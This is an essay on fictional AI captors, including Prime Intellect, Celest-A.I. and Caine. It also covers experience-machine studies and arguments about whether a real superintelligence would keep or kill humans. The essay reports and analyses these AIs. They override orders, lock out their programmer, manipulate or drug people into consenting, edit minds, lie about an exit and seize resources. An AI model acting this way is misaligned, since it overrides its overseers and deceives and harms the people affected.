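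Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics rank the two duties in the same order. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two laws. Roger Williams gave these laws to an AI with almost unlimited power in his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002.

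At first the laws work as their programmer, Lawrence, had hoped. After a man with a rifle opens fire in a television studio, the AI, Prime Intellect, won't let Lawrence go back on stage, even when he orders it to. Lawrence finds this annoying but reassuring. Then Prime Intellect discovers that the communication chips in its processors, which exploit a loophole in quantum mechanics, also let it rearrange matter. Out of curiosity, it scans a nearby hospital and finds Caroline Hubert, a 106-year-old cancer patient whose heart has just stopped after a morphine overdose. It restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and then removes the tumours. It still doesn't know enough about the human body to be sure of keeping her alive, so it makes itself more powerful.

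The process ends in what the characters call the Change, when Prime Intellect replaces the physical universe with a more compact version that records only what matters to people. Everyone lives inside it, immortal, with nearly every wish granted. (Williams explained in *Technical Background* that he made this possible by assuming the universe was a big computer to begin with.) About six hundred years later, Caroline is a star of a sport in which people die as horribly as they can before Prime Intellect brings them back.

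In the novel, Prime Intellect divides the impact of acting by the impact of not acting for each law, and it has to act whenever the result is below one. Saving Caroline did her almost no harm, while doing nothing would have killed her, so the fraction was close to zero. Lawrence had defined "human" in a way that left out aliens and animals, so shutting down the hundreds of other planets with life counted as no harm. The numerator was zero, which made the fraction zero however small the chance that aliens would one day threaten people. Prime Intellect therefore made all those planets inactive, over Lawrence's objections. Lawrence tells Caroline that he can look at the AI's workings but not alter them, because it locked him out while it was treating her.

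Caroline finds a way to make Prime Intellect undo the Change. She and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people, where they have children and eventually die of old age. But in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay about the novel, Williams suggested that Prime Intellect, having learned that people don't always know what they need, might have staged the escape and kept everyone captive.

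### The pony game

Unlike the humanoids and Prime Intellect, which override what people want, the AI in Iceman's "Friendship Is Optimal" (2012) has to ask first. The story is fan fiction of the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, and Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety. The original announcement called it a story about "an optimizer" and thanked readers of the forum LessWrong for their editing.

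A toy company commissions an online game from a studio whose head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI researchers. An AI she made for an earlier game had shown signs of wanting to take over the world, and her team had shut it down. She wants the next one to be harmless. She models it on Princess Celestia, the ruler of the cartoon's pony kingdom, Equestria, and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, describes what follows at length.

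The AI, Celest-A.I., learns how to copy a human mind into the game, which destroys the body. It needs the person's spoken or written consent, and it may not coerce anyone directly. The first people to go are often terminally ill, though one is a girl running away from an abusive mother. A lonely student called David agrees to go once Celest-A.I. has played on his failures with women. As people leave, their jobs go undone and life outside gets worse, so more people leave. The last man on Earth never agrees, and he dies. Celest-A.I. then turns the planet into computer hardware, followed by the rest of the galaxy and other galaxies.

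### From a kind goal to a closed world

An AI can get from "friendship and ponies" to holding people captive in six steps, although the phrase doesn't mention captivity. The plot shows some of these steps and leaves the reader to infer the others.

1. The goal has no point at which enough is enough. An AI that wants to satisfy people's values as much as possible will go on looking for improvements after everyone is fairly content.
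2. Outside the game, the AI can reach a player only through a screen for a few hours a day. Inside, it controls everything around them, and it can read their mind to find out what they value. It can nearly always do better for somebody who is inside.
3. Satisfaction counts only if it comes through friendship and ponies. A woman with a happy marriage and a job she loves may score almost nothing, because neither has any ponies in it.
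4. People die, and each death ends that person's score for good. A mind in a computer can last as long as the computer does.
5. The AI wants consent only because it can't proceed without it. It has no reason to care whether the person has understood the offer, as long as they say the right words.
6. Anyone who left would lower the total. Rival AIs might interfere, and every extra mind needs hardware to run on. The AI therefore has reasons to keep people in, to stop others from building AIs, and to use any matter that doesn't count as human.

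Invented numbers can illustrate how lopsided the comparison in the third and fourth steps is. Suppose a woman who plays in the evenings gets one unit of pony-related satisfaction a year and has fifty years to live. Inside the game, she would get ten units a year for a million years, so bringing her in is worth 10 million units, while leaving her outside is worth 50. If she has a 1% chance of dying this year, giving her a year to think about it loses 100,000 units on average, which is 2,000 times what she could get from the game in the rest of her natural life.

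This gives Celest-A.I. a strong reason not to wait, so it cheats. Lars, a money-minded colleague of Hanna's, gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of the game's centres, apparently because the AI has put a good deal of real alcohol into his blood, and while drunk he agrees to enter the simulated world. He spends an unpleasant first month there as a pony called Hoppy Times. Then he lets Celest-A.I. alter his mind so that he will enjoy it, and complains that it should have made him want this sooner. It stares at him until he realises that it used the miserable month to make him want the change.

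Hanna told the AI to satisfy people's values through ponies, and specifying that means removed the one case in which a kind AI would have to leave people alone. If she had asked it only to satisfy people's values, someone whose strongest wish was to go on living on the real Earth would have had a claim to be left there. The AI might still have tried to change that person's mind, since they would die otherwise, but it would have had to give their wish some weight.

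A less ambitious goal would also prevent this outcome. An AI meant only to make Tuesday evening's session enjoyable would not need the galaxy's resources.

### Doing what the words ask

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this sort of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, explains that the AI does what its makers ask, but the easiest way to do it is destructive and one they did not foresee. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyze their facial muscles. John Danaher, in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, attributed the programmers' mistake to habits of mind. When people think about making others smile, they think of jokes and don't consider paralysis, but a superintelligence might not filter out that option.

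The AI could know exactly what its makers intended and still have no reason to act on it, because they gave it the goal they wrote down instead.

"Friendship Is Optimal", published two years before Bostrom's book, has nearly the same example. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that is about to release an artificial plague that would twist every human face into something like a smile. Celest-A.I. destroys the programmer's AI before it can release the plague.

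Celest-A.I. is a harder case, because Hanna gets much of what she wanted. The people in Equestria are healthy and have friends, and the AI that cares for them bears them no malice. Hanna's wording failed mostly in borderline cases of what counts as consent and what counts as human. The AI brings one alien species into the game because it happens to fit the definition of a human, and breaks down other species for parts because they don't. TV Tropes notes that some readers see the story as a utopia and miss the warning, which is understandable, since the people the AI kills at the end are all offstage.

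The makers might not reject the result, either. Hanna moves into the game herself and becomes Celestia's sister, Princess Luna. There are hints in the story that she foresaw most of what would happen and preferred it to whatever a more hostile AI would do. If so, this was more a grim compromise than an accident. Surprise alone can't make an outcome perverse, because people largely use AI in the hope that it will find solutions they hadn't thought of. The test is whether the makers would object on seeing the outcome, and it stops working once the AI can edit their minds.

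### Nozick's machine

Many people who read about Equestria feel that something must be wrong with living there, even for the ponies. Robert Nozick tried to show what is wrong with such a life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Every two years they would come out for a few hours to choose the next two years' experiences. Inside, they would think it was all really happening.

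Nozick thought people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and it is hard to say whether somebody in a tank is brave or kind. And a man-made world can be no deeper than what people can make.

His target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism were true, refusing the machine would be a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people wanting reality doesn't prove that reality is good for them in itself, since most people also want money. A better version of the argument says that the best explanation for so many people caring about reality for its own sake is that it really does matter. That version can be challenged by offering a better explanation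 of why people refuse the machine.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice permanent and said that the machines came from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy". Everyone else could have one too, so nobody needed to stay behind to look after others. This is fairly close to Celest-A.I.'s offer but much further from *The Matrix*, where, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people also have to worry about having been conquered and enslaved.

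### Asking people who are already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question and asking whether people would leave a machine they were already in. If they refuse to enter because they value reality, they should also want to leave.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put this question to philosophy students at the University of North Carolina. They read a scenario in which a stranger comes to their door and tells them that their brain has been in an experience machine all along, by mistake, in place of somebody else's. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, "or you can go back to your real life", in the wording quoted by the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022).

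De Brigard varied what readers were told about their life outside the simulation. One version gave no details. In another, the reader was really a prisoner in a maximum-security jail, and in a third, a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. About 24 students answered each version. In a follow-up, readers learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

Dan Weijers (2014) gave marketing and philosophy students Nozick's 1974 version and asked for their reasons. He also wrote a scenario about a stranger who has spent half her life in a machine and had most of her best experiences there, and asked which life she should choose from then on. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shortened version of Nozick's question. Richard Rowland (2017) asked people to choose for a stranger between two equally pleasant lives, one of them in a machine.

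| Study | Situation | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Outside, invited to enter | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Outside, invited to enter (short version) | 71% |
| De Brigard | Inside, nothing said about life outside | 54% |
| De Brigard | Inside, life outside very different | 41% |
| De Brigard | Inside, really a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard | Inside, really a prisoner | 13% |
| Weijers | A stranger, half her life already inside | About 45% |
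| Rowland | A stranger, both lives equally pleasant | Over 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only one figure from De Brigard's study, the 13% who chose reality when it meant life in prison. This makes reality look much less popular than it was in the study overall. Few people would swap a pleasant life for a prison cell, and Nozick had asked readers not to compare the machine with a life of misery. The version of the study that doesn't describe life outside is the fairest comparison with his question.

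With 24 people, a result of 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points either way, so the difference between the silent and artist versions could be chance. The gap between 54% and Weijers's 84% is probably too big to be chance. The basic result also seems solid. FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which succeeded.

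### Attachment, distrust or reality

De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, a tendency to stick with what one already has. The bias accounts particularly well for the artist version, in which half the students turned down being rich in Monaco. That life should have appealed both to hedonists and to people who value reality.

But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because about half the people chose to leave, although they knew nothing about where they were going. The simplest reading of the two figures is that some people want reality enough to leave a simulation for it, some would stay wherever they already were, and a few would choose the machine whether they started inside or outside it.

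It is also unclear whether those who stayed were biased toward the status quo. Everybody they had ever loved was in the machine with them, or seemed to be. Someone who won't leave their family for a stranger's version of "real life" may be attached to those people rather than to the status quo. The blog post argues that De Brigard's version removes the worry about abandoning others, but it seems at least as likely that it makes people worry about abandoning others by leaving the machine.

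The second explanation is that people distrust the machine. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine had rejected one of the story's rules, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. He judged that another 10% had imagined things that weren't in the story, though some of these had only said that the machine seemed unnatural, which is close to Nozick's own view. A further 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread the scenario in similar ways, compared with 39% of other people.

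That is a lot of bad answers, but they don't overturn the result. If 84 people in 100 refuse and one discards all 53% of them whom Weijers's three figures cover, about 39 refusals remain against 16 acceptances, so 71% of the remaining answers still favour reality. (Some of the 16 may have misread the question too.)

Distrust could also produce much of what looks like status quo bias. A cautious person won't climb into a tank on a scientist's word or let a stranger unplug their brain, so they stay where they are in both cases. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard named risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a reason people might refuse the machine.

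Weijers asked about a stranger to try to avoid both problems, on the theory that people are more rational about lives that aren't their own. But people may also care less whether a stranger's life is real. Telling them that most of her good experiences had happened in the machine also pushed them toward choosing the machine. Even so, their answers split almost evenly.

Rowland's result suggests the opposite, but he didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Forced to choose, even a convinced hedonist might pick the real life, since it is just as pleasant and hedonism might be wrong. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) added that people may prefer the real life in such comparisons for moral reasons. For example, a scientist's discoveries help others only if they are real.

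Together, the experiments suggest that most people care about reality, but that many of them would give it up for a large enough gain or to keep the life they have. Nozick's argument therefore fails as a quick refutation of hedonism, though this doesn't show that hedonism is true. The participants were mostly students at English-speaking universities, and their answers are weak evidence of what anybody would do if offered a real machine.

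### The parts of captivity that Nozick left out

Equestria is in some ways better than the tank. The people in it know they are in a computer. Each lives in a separate region built around their tastes, but the ponies they meet there can have minds of their own. When David moves in, Celest-A.I. gives his pony girlfriend, Butterscotch, a full mind, though it also rewrites some of her past. Someone who values reality mainly for true beliefs and real company has much less to complain about here than in Nozick's machine.

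Williams worried instead that a life with every wish granted would not stay pleasant. In his essay he argued that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a puzzle because it changes them. He had known card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. In his blurb for the novel, Williams promises a future without war, famine or sickness, "and nothing to do". Underhill faces a similar future, and in *The Matrix* the machines' first simulation was perfect but failed.

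Celest-A.I. answers the boredom objection by making David learn magic from scratch, because he values learning things that way. An AI that understood people well enough would presumably give them the right amount of frustration. Williams thought that immortal people might also need to forget things from time to time, or they would run out of ways to grow. Boredom is therefore a much weaker argument against a captor that knows people better than they know themselves than against one that takes their wishes too literally.

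The better objection to Equestria is about how people get in and whether they can get out. Nozick's customers know what they are choosing, and in his first version they come out every two years and can decide to stay out. Celest-A.I.'s recruits have no body to go back to. The nearest thing to an exit is death, which the AI allows if it is convinced that dying would satisfy the person's values. One can think that Lars has a better life as Hoppy Times than he ever had as Lars, and that the AI still wronged him by getting him drunk to obtain his consent.

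His later contentment can't settle the matter, even if we ignore that Celest-A.I. edited his mind to produce it. When De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were in a machine because of a clerical error, about half said they would stay, though they had never agreed to enter.

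## What changes when the captor only wants to entertain?

Captives can hurt a captor that wants to entertain them by being bored. Celest-A.I. hardly has this problem, because it can read its ponies' minds and alter them. Caine, the ringmaster of *The Amazing Digital Circus*, has almost as much power over his captives' surroundings but very little idea what they think or feel. By the eighth of the nine episodes, their lack of enthusiasm has driven him to torture them.

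The software company C&A built Caine as an experiment in machine creativity. His name stands for Creative Artificial Intelligence Networking Entity. According to a post by Gooseworx, the show's creator, on The Amazing Digital Circus Wiki, Caine chose the name first and made it an acronym later to seem more professional. Synnistry's fan analysis, *Did Bubble Cause Caine’s Deletion in The Amazing Digital Circus?*, describes the company's attempt to build a better version. A blue dot representing a second AI produces more coherent work than Caine's red dot, until the red dot breaks free and eats the blue one.

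Caine now looks after six people in cartoon bodies. Pomni is a jester, Jax is a rabbit who bullies the others, and Ragatha is a relentlessly cheerful rag doll. Gangle is a ribbon with a mask that breaks easily, and Zooble is a heap of mismatched toy parts. Kinger, a chess piece, has been there longest and is usually confused. They don't need to eat or sleep, and if someone shoots them they soon reappear. But they do have to fear "abstraction". A captive who gives up hope can turn into a black, many-eyed monster that no longer knows anyone. Caine drops these monsters into a cellar and leaves them there.

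Caine's daily adventures are supposed to prevent this by keeping everyone too busy to despair, but some of them probably make it more likely. One drags Pomni and Kinger down to hell. Another makes Gangle, who had given up her hopes of drawing manga and managed a fast-food restaurant, manage another one. At the end of her shift she stumbles into traffic, and Caine rescues her but marks her down for unprofessionalism.

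### An exit with nothing behind it

When Pomni arrives, a clown named Kaufmo has just abstracted after writing "Exit" hundreds of times on the walls of his room. Pomni has glimpsed an exit door too, but Caine tells her she was hallucinating. She finds it again and follows it through a maze of deserted offices into the void around the circus, where Caine has to fetch her. He then admits that he made the door. He seems to have lied because he was embarrassed that he hadn't finished what was behind it. It doesn't seem to occur to him that a door like this could help drive someone mad.

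In the second episode, Caine sends the group to recover stolen maple syrup. A glitch drops Pomni and one of the thieves, a gummy alligator named Gummigoo, into a storage area outside the map. Gummigoo sees a lifeless copy of himself there and realises that he is a non-player character, or NPC, a program that Caine made to fill out a game. The sick mother he has been stealing for is just a detail of his backstory. Pomni persuades him to live at the circus, where Caine deletes him on sight. Caine says there is no telling what could happen if he starts "losing track of who's a human and who's an NPC."

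Caine's rule against letting NPCs into the circus is fairly sensible. Everybody there looks like a cartoon, he has trouble telling humans from NPCs, and he deletes NPCs without hesitation, so he could kill one of the people he is trying to amuse by mistake. But he doesn't notice that Pomni has just lost a friend, Gummigoo. Two episodes later, Gummigoo turns up as a restaurant customer who has never met her.

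The finale makes the rule look worse because it reveals that Pomni, like Gummigoo, is a program. Her memories are of real events in someone else's life, whereas Caine invented Gummigoo's.

### The red button and the blue one

In the seventh episode, a mannequin named Abel tells the group that he helped develop the circus and knows a way out. They break into Caine's office and find a console with two buttons. The red one will keep them in the circus, and the blue one will release them. Pomni suspects a trick. While the group hesitates, Jax has a panic attack and presses the red button. Caine appears and congratulates them: "You picked the good ending, where you realize you'd rather stay with me." Abel was an NPC, the escape was that day's adventure, and the blue button would have sent them to a place called Shrimp Town.

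The Cosmic Circus's *The Last Act Is A Fitting Finale For Fervent Fans* compares Jax's decision to the choice of pills in *The Matrix*. The colours are reversed, since red is the way out in the film. Gooseworx may have swapped them to mislead viewers who know the film, or she may simply have thought that the button nobody should press ought to be red. The more important difference is who makes the offer. Morpheus has already escaped and offers a red pill that works, whereas Caine designed both buttons and neither leads out.

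The Architect in *The Matrix* keeps people quiet by giving them a choice they are barely aware of. Caine wants his captives to choose him, so he has to invent an alternative for them to reject. Only one frightened person presses a button, which is no evidence that the group prefers him, but Caine takes it as a vote of confidence from all six.

It also loses him whatever trust he had. Jax accuses him of tampering with their minds, which Caine had always said he couldn't do. There had been signs that he could, as when a vote in an earlier episode turned Jax vegan and a splash of "stupid sauce" left Ragatha unable to keep her thoughts to herself. Caine admits he can add temporary modifiers to make adventures more exciting, then says anything stronger would end badly. This reminds Kinger of Scratch, the first person to abstract, and Caine panics and leaves.

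If Caine can change what people think, he could perhaps have made his captives adore his adventures. What happened to Scratch is one reason for him not to try. Another is that he wants to know whether his work is any good, and he couldn't learn that from applause he had programmed himself. Celest-A.I. has no such reason to hold back, because a pony's satisfaction counts toward its goal however it comes about.

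### Why he turns on them

In the third episode, Caine gives Zooble a therapy session to find out why they keep skipping his adventures. Zooble explains that they hate the body they are stuck in, something Caine has been told before and forgotten. When Zooble adds that nobody likes the adventures, Caine stammers that making them is "all I exist to do" and the world around him starts to glitch. The two end up swapping places, with Zooble as the therapist.

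The wiki quotes several descriptions of Caine that Gooseworx gave in 2023, in posts and at a fan event. "Caine isn't evil, he's just kind of oblivious," she wrote, adding that he tries his best. She also said that there were many human emotions he didn't feel, and that she would call him an antagonist but not a villain, since he does harm without meaning to. This describes the early episodes well, but it fits the eighth, released in March 2026, less well because he hurts people on purpose in that episode.

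Caine clearly isn't indifferent, because an indifferent AI would not hold a vote for favourite circus character or fall apart when it got no votes. Whether he means well is harder to say. He rescues his captives, repairs them when they glitch and asks for their opinions. But when he lets them try ideas from a suggestion box in the fifth episode, they enjoy some of the results, including a quiet evening of looking at the stars. Someone who mainly wanted them to be happy would have been delighted, but Caine is annoyed that they prefer their own ideas to his and cuts the last adventure short.

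He is more needy than well-meaning. He wants to be the reason people enjoy themselves, and he is kind to them as long as he thinks kindness will work.

In the fourth episode, one captive, Jax, thinks malice isn't in Caine's nature. Another, Zooble, thinks Caine holds back only because he likes them, and that they shouldn't push their luck. Zooble turns out to be right. In the eighth episode, the captives give up on leaving and concentrate on looking after one another, which leaves Caine with even less of a role. He declares himself a god, complains that "humans just aren't a relatable sculpting material", and forces them through adventures he designed to be painful.

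Set Side B's *Sundry Sunday*, a weekly column on a games blog, points out that this episode makes the comparison with AM explicit. AM and Caine now behave much alike, but AM hates the whole species that made it, whereas Caine is angry with six people who don't like his work. Praise would probably have stopped Caine, though it would have made no difference to AM. For most of the series, everyone except Zooble avoids criticising Caine, which may partly explain why he stays harmless for so long.

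Caine's captives also include Kinger, one of his programmers. Kinger thinks clearly only in the dark, so Pomni puts a bucket over his head and questions him. He tells her the captives can conjure objects just as Caine can. Pomni conjures the fake exit door and uses it to reach a computer console. The others distract Caine with insults while Kinger tries to repair Caine's code, but in his hurry Kinger deletes Caine. The circus then starts to disintegrate, because Caine was holding it together.

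### Copies and their owners

While looking through Caine's files, Kinger found out that the captives are brain scans. Scratch had been developing a scanner, and Caine had found a folder of scans and worked out how to run them. The captives came into existence inside the circus, so nobody had to abduct them or trick them into a game.

Pomni and Kinger start to rebuild the circus, and their example helps Ragatha, Gangle and Zooble recover from the news. Jax doesn't recover, and abstracts. Pomni enters his mind and learns about Ribbit, a friend who had persuaded him to talk about his life. He was so ashamed of this that he pushed her away, and she later abstracted. Pomni comforts him but can't bring him back. The others make a tent to shelter the monster he has become, which is much kinder than keeping him in Caine's cellar.

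Then Caine comes back, sorry and less powerful. He uses social media accounts to put together a presentation on what the captives' originals have been doing. Most of the originals are doing well. Caine hands control of the circus to the captives and lives with them as an equal.

The copies' captivity therefore ends without any of them leaving the simulation. They can decide how to spend their days, but they still depend on a computer that they can't see from the outside, and its owner could presumably switch it off.

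*Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's anthology series, had earlier shown humans holding copies captive. In "White Christmas" (2014), a woman named Greta pays for a copy of her mind to run her house and make her toast the way she likes it. The copy believes that it is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, the technician, makes it live through three weeks with nothing to do in a few seconds. He then does the same with six months, and the copy begs for a job. Matt has nothing against the copy and just doesn't think it counts as a person. Police later get a confession from a copy of a murder suspect. An officer then sets that copy to experience a thousand years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day, and leaves it running over Christmas.

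Robert Daly in "USS Callister" (2017) resembles Caine more closely. He is the resentful co-founder of a games company, and he copies his colleagues into a private game where they have to play the admiring crew of his starship. When a new arrival named Nanette refuses, he removes her mouth and nose so that she can't breathe until she gives in. Like Caine, he wants devotion, but he understands his captives' fear and uses it. The crew fly into a software update that they expect to delete them, but they end up in the public version of the game with nobody in charge of them. Pomni's group gets roughly the same bargain nine years later. In the 2025 sequel, Nanette's copy wakes up in the body of her comatose original, with the rest of the crew stuck in her head.

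### GLaDOS and the dungeon's AI

Caine also belongs to a line of captors who are funny because they describe terrible things in the tone of a public announcement. The best known is GLaDOS, an AI that runs an underground laboratory in the puzzle game *Portal* (2007). The player's character, Chell, has to solve dangerous test chambers while GLaDOS promises her cake. When Chell finishes the last one, GLaDOS tries to drop her into a fire. The fan wiki notes that GLaDOS and Caine both control everything around them, get frustrated with their humans, and keep doing what they were made to do.

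But GLaDOS doesn't care whether Chell enjoys the tests. In *Portal 2* (2011), whoever is connected to the laboratory's central body feels a rush of pleasure when someone completes a test, though the pleasure wears off with repetition. GLaDOS can therefore use other test subjects. She builds two robots to do the testing and eventually lets Chell go, saying that killing her is too much trouble. Caine can't replace his captives this way. He has made hundreds of NPCs, and one of them, Ming, wins his favourite-character vote, but he still wants the approval of six people who didn't vote for him.

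In Matt Dinniman's *Dungeon Crawler Carl* novels, which began in 2020, aliens flatten Earth's buildings and offer the survivors a place in an eighteen-level dungeon, which they broadcast across the galaxy as entertainment. Carl goes in with his ex-girlfriend's cat. The AI that runs the dungeon hands out loot and sarcastic achievements, and is fixated on Carl's bare feet. It too is an entertainer, but its audience is outside the dungeon, so Carl's terror can be good for the show. Popular contestants attract sponsors, which gives them a reason to perform. The AI starts out as the game master for an alien company and becomes harder to control as the series goes on, so the books become more of an AI-captivity story.

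Entertainment is therefore a safer motive when the captives are the audience. Caine fails by his own standards when his mistakes make his captives unhappy, whereas a broadcaster could make Carl miserable for years and still consider the season a success.

### Is it about AI or loneliness?

Bloody Disgusting's *‘The Amazing Digital Circus’ Is Gen Alpha’s First Great Horror Story* calls the series perhaps the first mature work about growing up alongside generative AI. It describes Caine as code that mimics fun, and says adults should learn from the way he eventually listens. The Daily Fandom's *What Makes Us Human?*, an essay written before the finale, compares his adventures to AI-written stories. Caine has only ever known the circus, so he has nothing to draw on when people ask him for something realistic. The essay also likens him to social media feeds and to television made for people looking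 at their phones, because he distracts his captives from despair without helping them.

Work on the pilot began in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI as most viewers know it can't have been the starting point. The later episodes are more directly about AI. In the seventh, Caine answers a question by consulting a "Chinese room", a joke about the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Kinger's explanation of "creative AI" comes in the eighth.

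The comparison with social media works only up to a point. A feed's users are free to leave, and it keeps them by predicting well what they will watch. Caine is so bad at guessing what his captives will enjoy that they would soon leave if they could.

The finale weakened The Daily Fandom's larger argument, which contrasted Caine, as an AI, with six messy and deeply human captives. The Daily Fandom said that AI can't express jealousy and suggested that Caine had picked up his insecurity from Zooble. But the captives are software too, so anyone who thinks software can't have feelings must also think Pomni has none. Caine's reaction to the suggestion box also looks a lot like jealousy.

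Other critics hardly treat the series as a story about AI. In TheWrap's reading, the characters abstract when they retreat into their own anxieties, and looking after one another gives them the strength to go on. The A.V. Club's *Who fits under The Amazing Digital Circus’ big tent?* calls abstraction an imperfect metaphor for depression or suicide. It also notes that Gooseworx is a trans woman and that several of her characters have bodies that don't match how they see themselves.

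The makers' comments mostly support this view. Gooseworx told Cartoon Brew in 2023 that above all she wanted the show to feel "kind of lonely". Luke Lerdwichagul, co-founder of the studio, Glitch, told YouTube in November 2024 that the show had lessons about "accepting where you are", which fairly summarizes the ending released a year and a half later.

The strongest evidence for reading the series as a story about loneliness and friendship is that Jax abstracts while Caine is deleted. Captivity has made Jax's troubles worse, but guilt about a friend finally breaks him. This reading explains much less about Caine, whose decline takes up a good part of four episodes and makes most sense as a story about a machine that is bad at its only purpose. The series spends more time on the captives than on Caine, so the critics who call it a story about friendship are probably closer to its main subject.

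### The audience and the ending

The pilot had about 441 million YouTube views by June 2026, and Newsday's *'Indie animation' moves from YouTube to the big screen* reported that episodes regularly pass 100 million. The last two episodes opened in cinemas on 4 June as *The Last Act*. The distributor had planned four days on 900 American screens but expanded to more than 2,000 screens because demand was so high. The film took $36.6 million worldwide in its opening weekend. It was first at the American box office on its opening day and fifth over the weekend.

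View counts include repeat viewings, so they don't show how many people know the series. A survey for YouTube in May 2024, when only two episodes were out, found that 22% of Americans aged 14 to 24 had heard of it. The survey covered 350 people online, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. It left out younger children, who seem to be a large part of the audience. Bloody Disgusting puts the most devoted fans between eight and sixteen.

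Footage leaked in May, and people began arguing about the ending before most could see it. During the arguments, Gooseworx called the project "way more trouble than it’s worth", according to The Express Tribune's *'The Amazing Digital Circus' creator says fandom pressure left her unable to*. Gallagher (2026), in *Every Main Character's Ending Ranked Worst to Best*, wrote that some fans felt vindicated by the twist, which many had guessed, while others felt betrayed. He thought the series let Caine off too lightly for what he did. Moonlight had hoped in April that the finale would show there was a life outside the circus, and it did, but the originals were already living that life.

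sdshamshel (2026), in *Emergent Pain Play*, a blog post from November, suggested that fans had used the show's gaps as a place for their own ideas, and that a definite ending closed some of those gaps. Viewers who cared mostly about Pomni may also have felt short-changed, because so much of the finale is about Jax. This seems plausible, and it is close to what Jenkins predicted for *Lost*, but nobody appears to have measured how many fans disliked the ending or why.

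Glitch is now returning to some parts of the story that the series left out. Burlingame (2026), in *The Amazing Digital Circus is Launching a Spinoff*, reported that *Sideshow*, a seven-episode miniseries, will begin on 11 December 2026, with stories set "before, between, and maybe even after" the original series.

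## Would a real superintelligence keep people captive?

A real superintelligence probably wouldn't keep people captive for most of the reasons the stories give. The fictional captors want people for their body heat, or want to punish, protect, amuse or study them, and all of these goals require people specifically. Most researchers who worry about superintelligence expect it wouldn't need people for anything, so they fear it would kill everyone or push them aside. A smaller group thinks some kinds of captivity are likely enough to prepare for, though their concern is mostly with simulated minds.

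### Why indifference would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known statement of the case in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but people are made of atoms that it could use for something else. The argument assumes that the AI has a goal that isn't about people, such as proving theorems, and that more matter and energy would help it reach that goal. It would then take the farmland and sunlight whether or not anyone relied on them, and people would "tend to die as a side effect", as Nate Soares, the institute's president, told the podcast Clearer Thinking.

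In a 2023 forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an indifferent AI might kill people because living things contain a great deal of energy it could use. He was answering the objection that such an AI would be just as likely to leave people alone, since it has no particular reason to kill them.

Other researchers have made the same point against the films. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, wrote that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the "robot uprising" and see the danger in indifferent AI. He thought people imagine spontaneously hostile AI because they tend to expect human motives everywhere. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and argue that careless organisations and competition between developers can also cause a catastrophe, without any intention to harm.

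Revenge is an unlikely motive for a superintelligence to keep people captive. People probably evolved a taste for revenge because it deters others from harming them, but AM has nobody left to deter.

Yudkowsky and Soares worked the argument out more fully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in an online supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They had often heard people suggest that an AI would keep humans around because it valued something humans provide, such as art or truth. They tested this on a deliberately dull example, an AI that values symmetry. Human beings are symmetrical, and they make a lot of car wheels, but this wouldn't save them:

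1. The AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something much more symmetrical.
2. If for some reason only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical one. It would have no use for the particular people alive today.
3. It wouldn't let the clones run around. Storing them cheaply would leave room for more of them, so they would probably end up on something like a farm.
4. The farm would last only until the AI found a better source of symmetry.

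Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of chickens. Farmers wanted eggs and meat, and they kept hens in miserable conditions because it was cheap. They also bred birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk. Companies are now trying to make meat without animals, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows. The machines in *The Matrix* would have no reason to use people for power in the first place, since there are better ways to make electricity, as the power plant calculation showed.

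The third step allows for captivity, and a nastier kind than the pods. An AI that needed humans for some narrow purpose would have no reason to give them a pleasant simulated city unless the purpose required it. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to have such a purpose, and the fourth step suggests the captivity wouldn't last.

### Servants, pets and audiences

Gregory Stock, a writer on technology and evolution, thinks a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it, and no need to enslave them because they already serve it willingly, according to Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* That seems a fair description of the present, when people build the data centres and keep the power on. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it depends on robots never becoming able to do this work.

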